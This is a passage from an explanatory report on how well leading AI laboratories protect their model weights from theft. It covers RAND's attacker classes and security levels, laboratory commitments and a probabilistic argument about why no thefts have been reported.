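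The team then estimated how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker, defined by their resources.

| RAND's class of attacker | Roughly comparable to | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One capable person working for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person working for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals working for several months | Up to $1 million |
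| 4. Standard operations by leading state-level hackers | A hundred professionals working for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people working for years | Up to $1 billion |

Each of the five security levels is meant to stop most attacks by the class of attacker with the same number. A laboratory at Level 3, for instance, should be able to resist a criminal gang or a disloyal employee, but probably not a state that targets it. Nevo and colleagues described roughly what measures each level would require. They thought that no laboratory could reach Level 5 at the time, and that reaching it would require help from national security agencies.

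Under these classes, a $30 million theft would cost more than a standard state operation would spend but would be well within the budget of a top-priority one. A state would have little financial reason to spend $1 billion stealing a model that cost $500 million to train, so it would presumably be trying to save time, get round a shortage of chips, or learn what its rival could do.

The scale's feasibility figures are only expert judgements, because there were no known thefts of frontier weights from which to calculate them. Budgets are also a poor measure of the threat from insiders, since a single employee with broad permissions could be more dangerous than ten skilled outsiders. Ding belongs in the third class, yet Google had already given him the access that an outside group might spend months trying to get.

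### How secure the laboratories are

Developers have made some commitments based on RAND's security levels. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with Level 2 for models that could give significant help with serious attacks, Level 3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and Level 4 for models that could automate it. These targets apply once a model reaches a certain ability, so they aren't evidence of how secure Google's models are now.

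In May 2025, Anthropic, which uses its own scale, introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. They were designed to stop criminals, hacktivists and most insiders, roughly the attackers in RAND's third class. Anthropic said they were not meant to stop states that target the company in particular, or the insiders who could steal the weights most easily, sophisticated ones who have or can get lasting access to the systems that store them.

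One of Anthropic's protections is a limit on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that this makes them slow to steal. If a trillion-parameter model fills 1,000 gigabytes and no more than one megabyte can leave each second, copying it would take more than eleven days, which gives the company time to notice. The more than 14,000 pages that Ding copied would fill far less space and could leave much sooner, which is one reason his success is weak evidence that an insider could do the same with weights.

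The newest estimate for the leading laboratories was reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026. It put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below Level 3, according to two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify this and neither company immediately responded, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The estimate fits Anthropic's description of its protections and would mean that both companies remain exposed to China and other capable states.

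A laboratory should be able to reach Level 3 fairly quickly. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls, adapted from an American government standard, to deal with 31 highly feasible methods of attack. RAND designed the list for laboratories to implement step by step within six to 12 months. A laboratory or an outside auditor could then check the laboratory's security against the published list. But the list is meant to protect against organised criminals and insiders, so a laboratory that followed all of it would still have to worry about two other classes of attacker.

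The encryption that protects stored weights may also become less reliable. In the same week, America's National Security Agency warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though it and other agencies said the risk was not immediate and widespread. A thief could copy encrypted files now and wait for a way to read them. That would make more sense for diplomatic secrets than for weights, which could be out of date by then.

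### Why there may be no known thefts

The lack of a confirmed theft could mean that laboratories deter or stop thieves, that few people want weights enough to try, or that someone has stolen weights without the public finding out. Each explanation may be true for a different kind of thief, but they lead to different expectations.

If defences have prevented theft, laboratories should have records of failed attempts. Thieves should also go after less protected targets, and the laboratories with the weakest security should lose their weights first. There is some evidence of this. A criminal failed more than a dozen times to reach an unreleased Claude model, and a Discord group used a contractor's login to get into Mythos Preview. But both wanted access to a model, and there is no sign that they tried to take the weights. The alleged recordings at OpenAI also fit this explanation if Alfozan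 chose an easier target. However, defences near Level 3 would not explain why states have failed, and Ding's sentence seems too short to deter many people who hope to make millions.

If low demand is responsible, there should be few attempts of any kind, and rivals should be getting what they want in other ways. Distillation is an obvious substitute, and investigators for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. If this explanation is right, attempts to steal weights should become more common if providers make distillation harder, open-weight models fall further behind, or thieves get more chips.

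The distillation campaigns are also evidence that some laboratories had not stolen weights by the summer of 2026. Zhipu gave up on using Anthropic's Fable because of its safeguards, which would not have stopped anyone who had a copy of Fable's weights. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude are weaker evidence, because even a laboratory that had the weights might prefer to send requests to Anthropic and use Anthropic's chips instead of its own. A spy agency that had stolen a model might also keep it from commercial laboratories, for fear that one of them would reveal the theft.

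If thefts have succeeded undetected, the public record would look much as it does now, perhaps until a defector, a court case or an odd similarity between two models exposed one years later. Google took 19 months to discover what Ding had been doing, even though it had logged his activity. A company can also detect a theft and keep quiet. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messages early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its staff about the break-in but not the public.

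How much the silence should reassure anyone depends on the chance that the public would have heard. Let s be the chance, before considering the silence, that a certain kind of thief has succeeded, and d the chance that the public would know by now if they had. Given that the public has heard nothing, the chance that a theft happened is

s(1 − d) / (1 − s·d).

Suppose that s is 10% for three kinds of thief. The values of d are guesses.

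| Kind of thief | Chance that the public would know (d) | Chance of a theft, given the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants to publish the weights | 95% | 0.6% |
| A criminal who wants a ransom or a buyer | 80% | 2.2% |
| A state that wants to use them in secret | 20% | 8.2% |

The lack of reported thefts almost rules out theft by someone who wants to publish the weights, since a leak of a leading model would be noticed within hours, as LLaMA's and Mistral's were. It is also good evidence against theft by criminals, because they need to contact a victim or a buyer. It lowers the estimate for theft by a state only from 10% to about 8%, and the public record should barely change anyone's view of how likely secret thefts by governments are.

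For criminals, low demand is probably the main explanation. They would need expensive chips to run a frontier model, open-weight models are good enough for much of what they do, and stolen keys are easier to get. For rival companies, distillation has been cheaper than theft and carries less risk of prison. These reasons apply less well to a powerful government, which may have the chips, the hackers and a use for the model that it would keep secret. The public evidence doesn't show whether such a government has tried and failed, decided not to try, or succeeded.

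The laboratories' own records would help. At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights illegally, as Alper reported. A long list of failed attempts would suggest that thieves want the weights and that the defences have stopped at least some attempts. An empty list would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that nobody had tried or that somebody had got in undetected.
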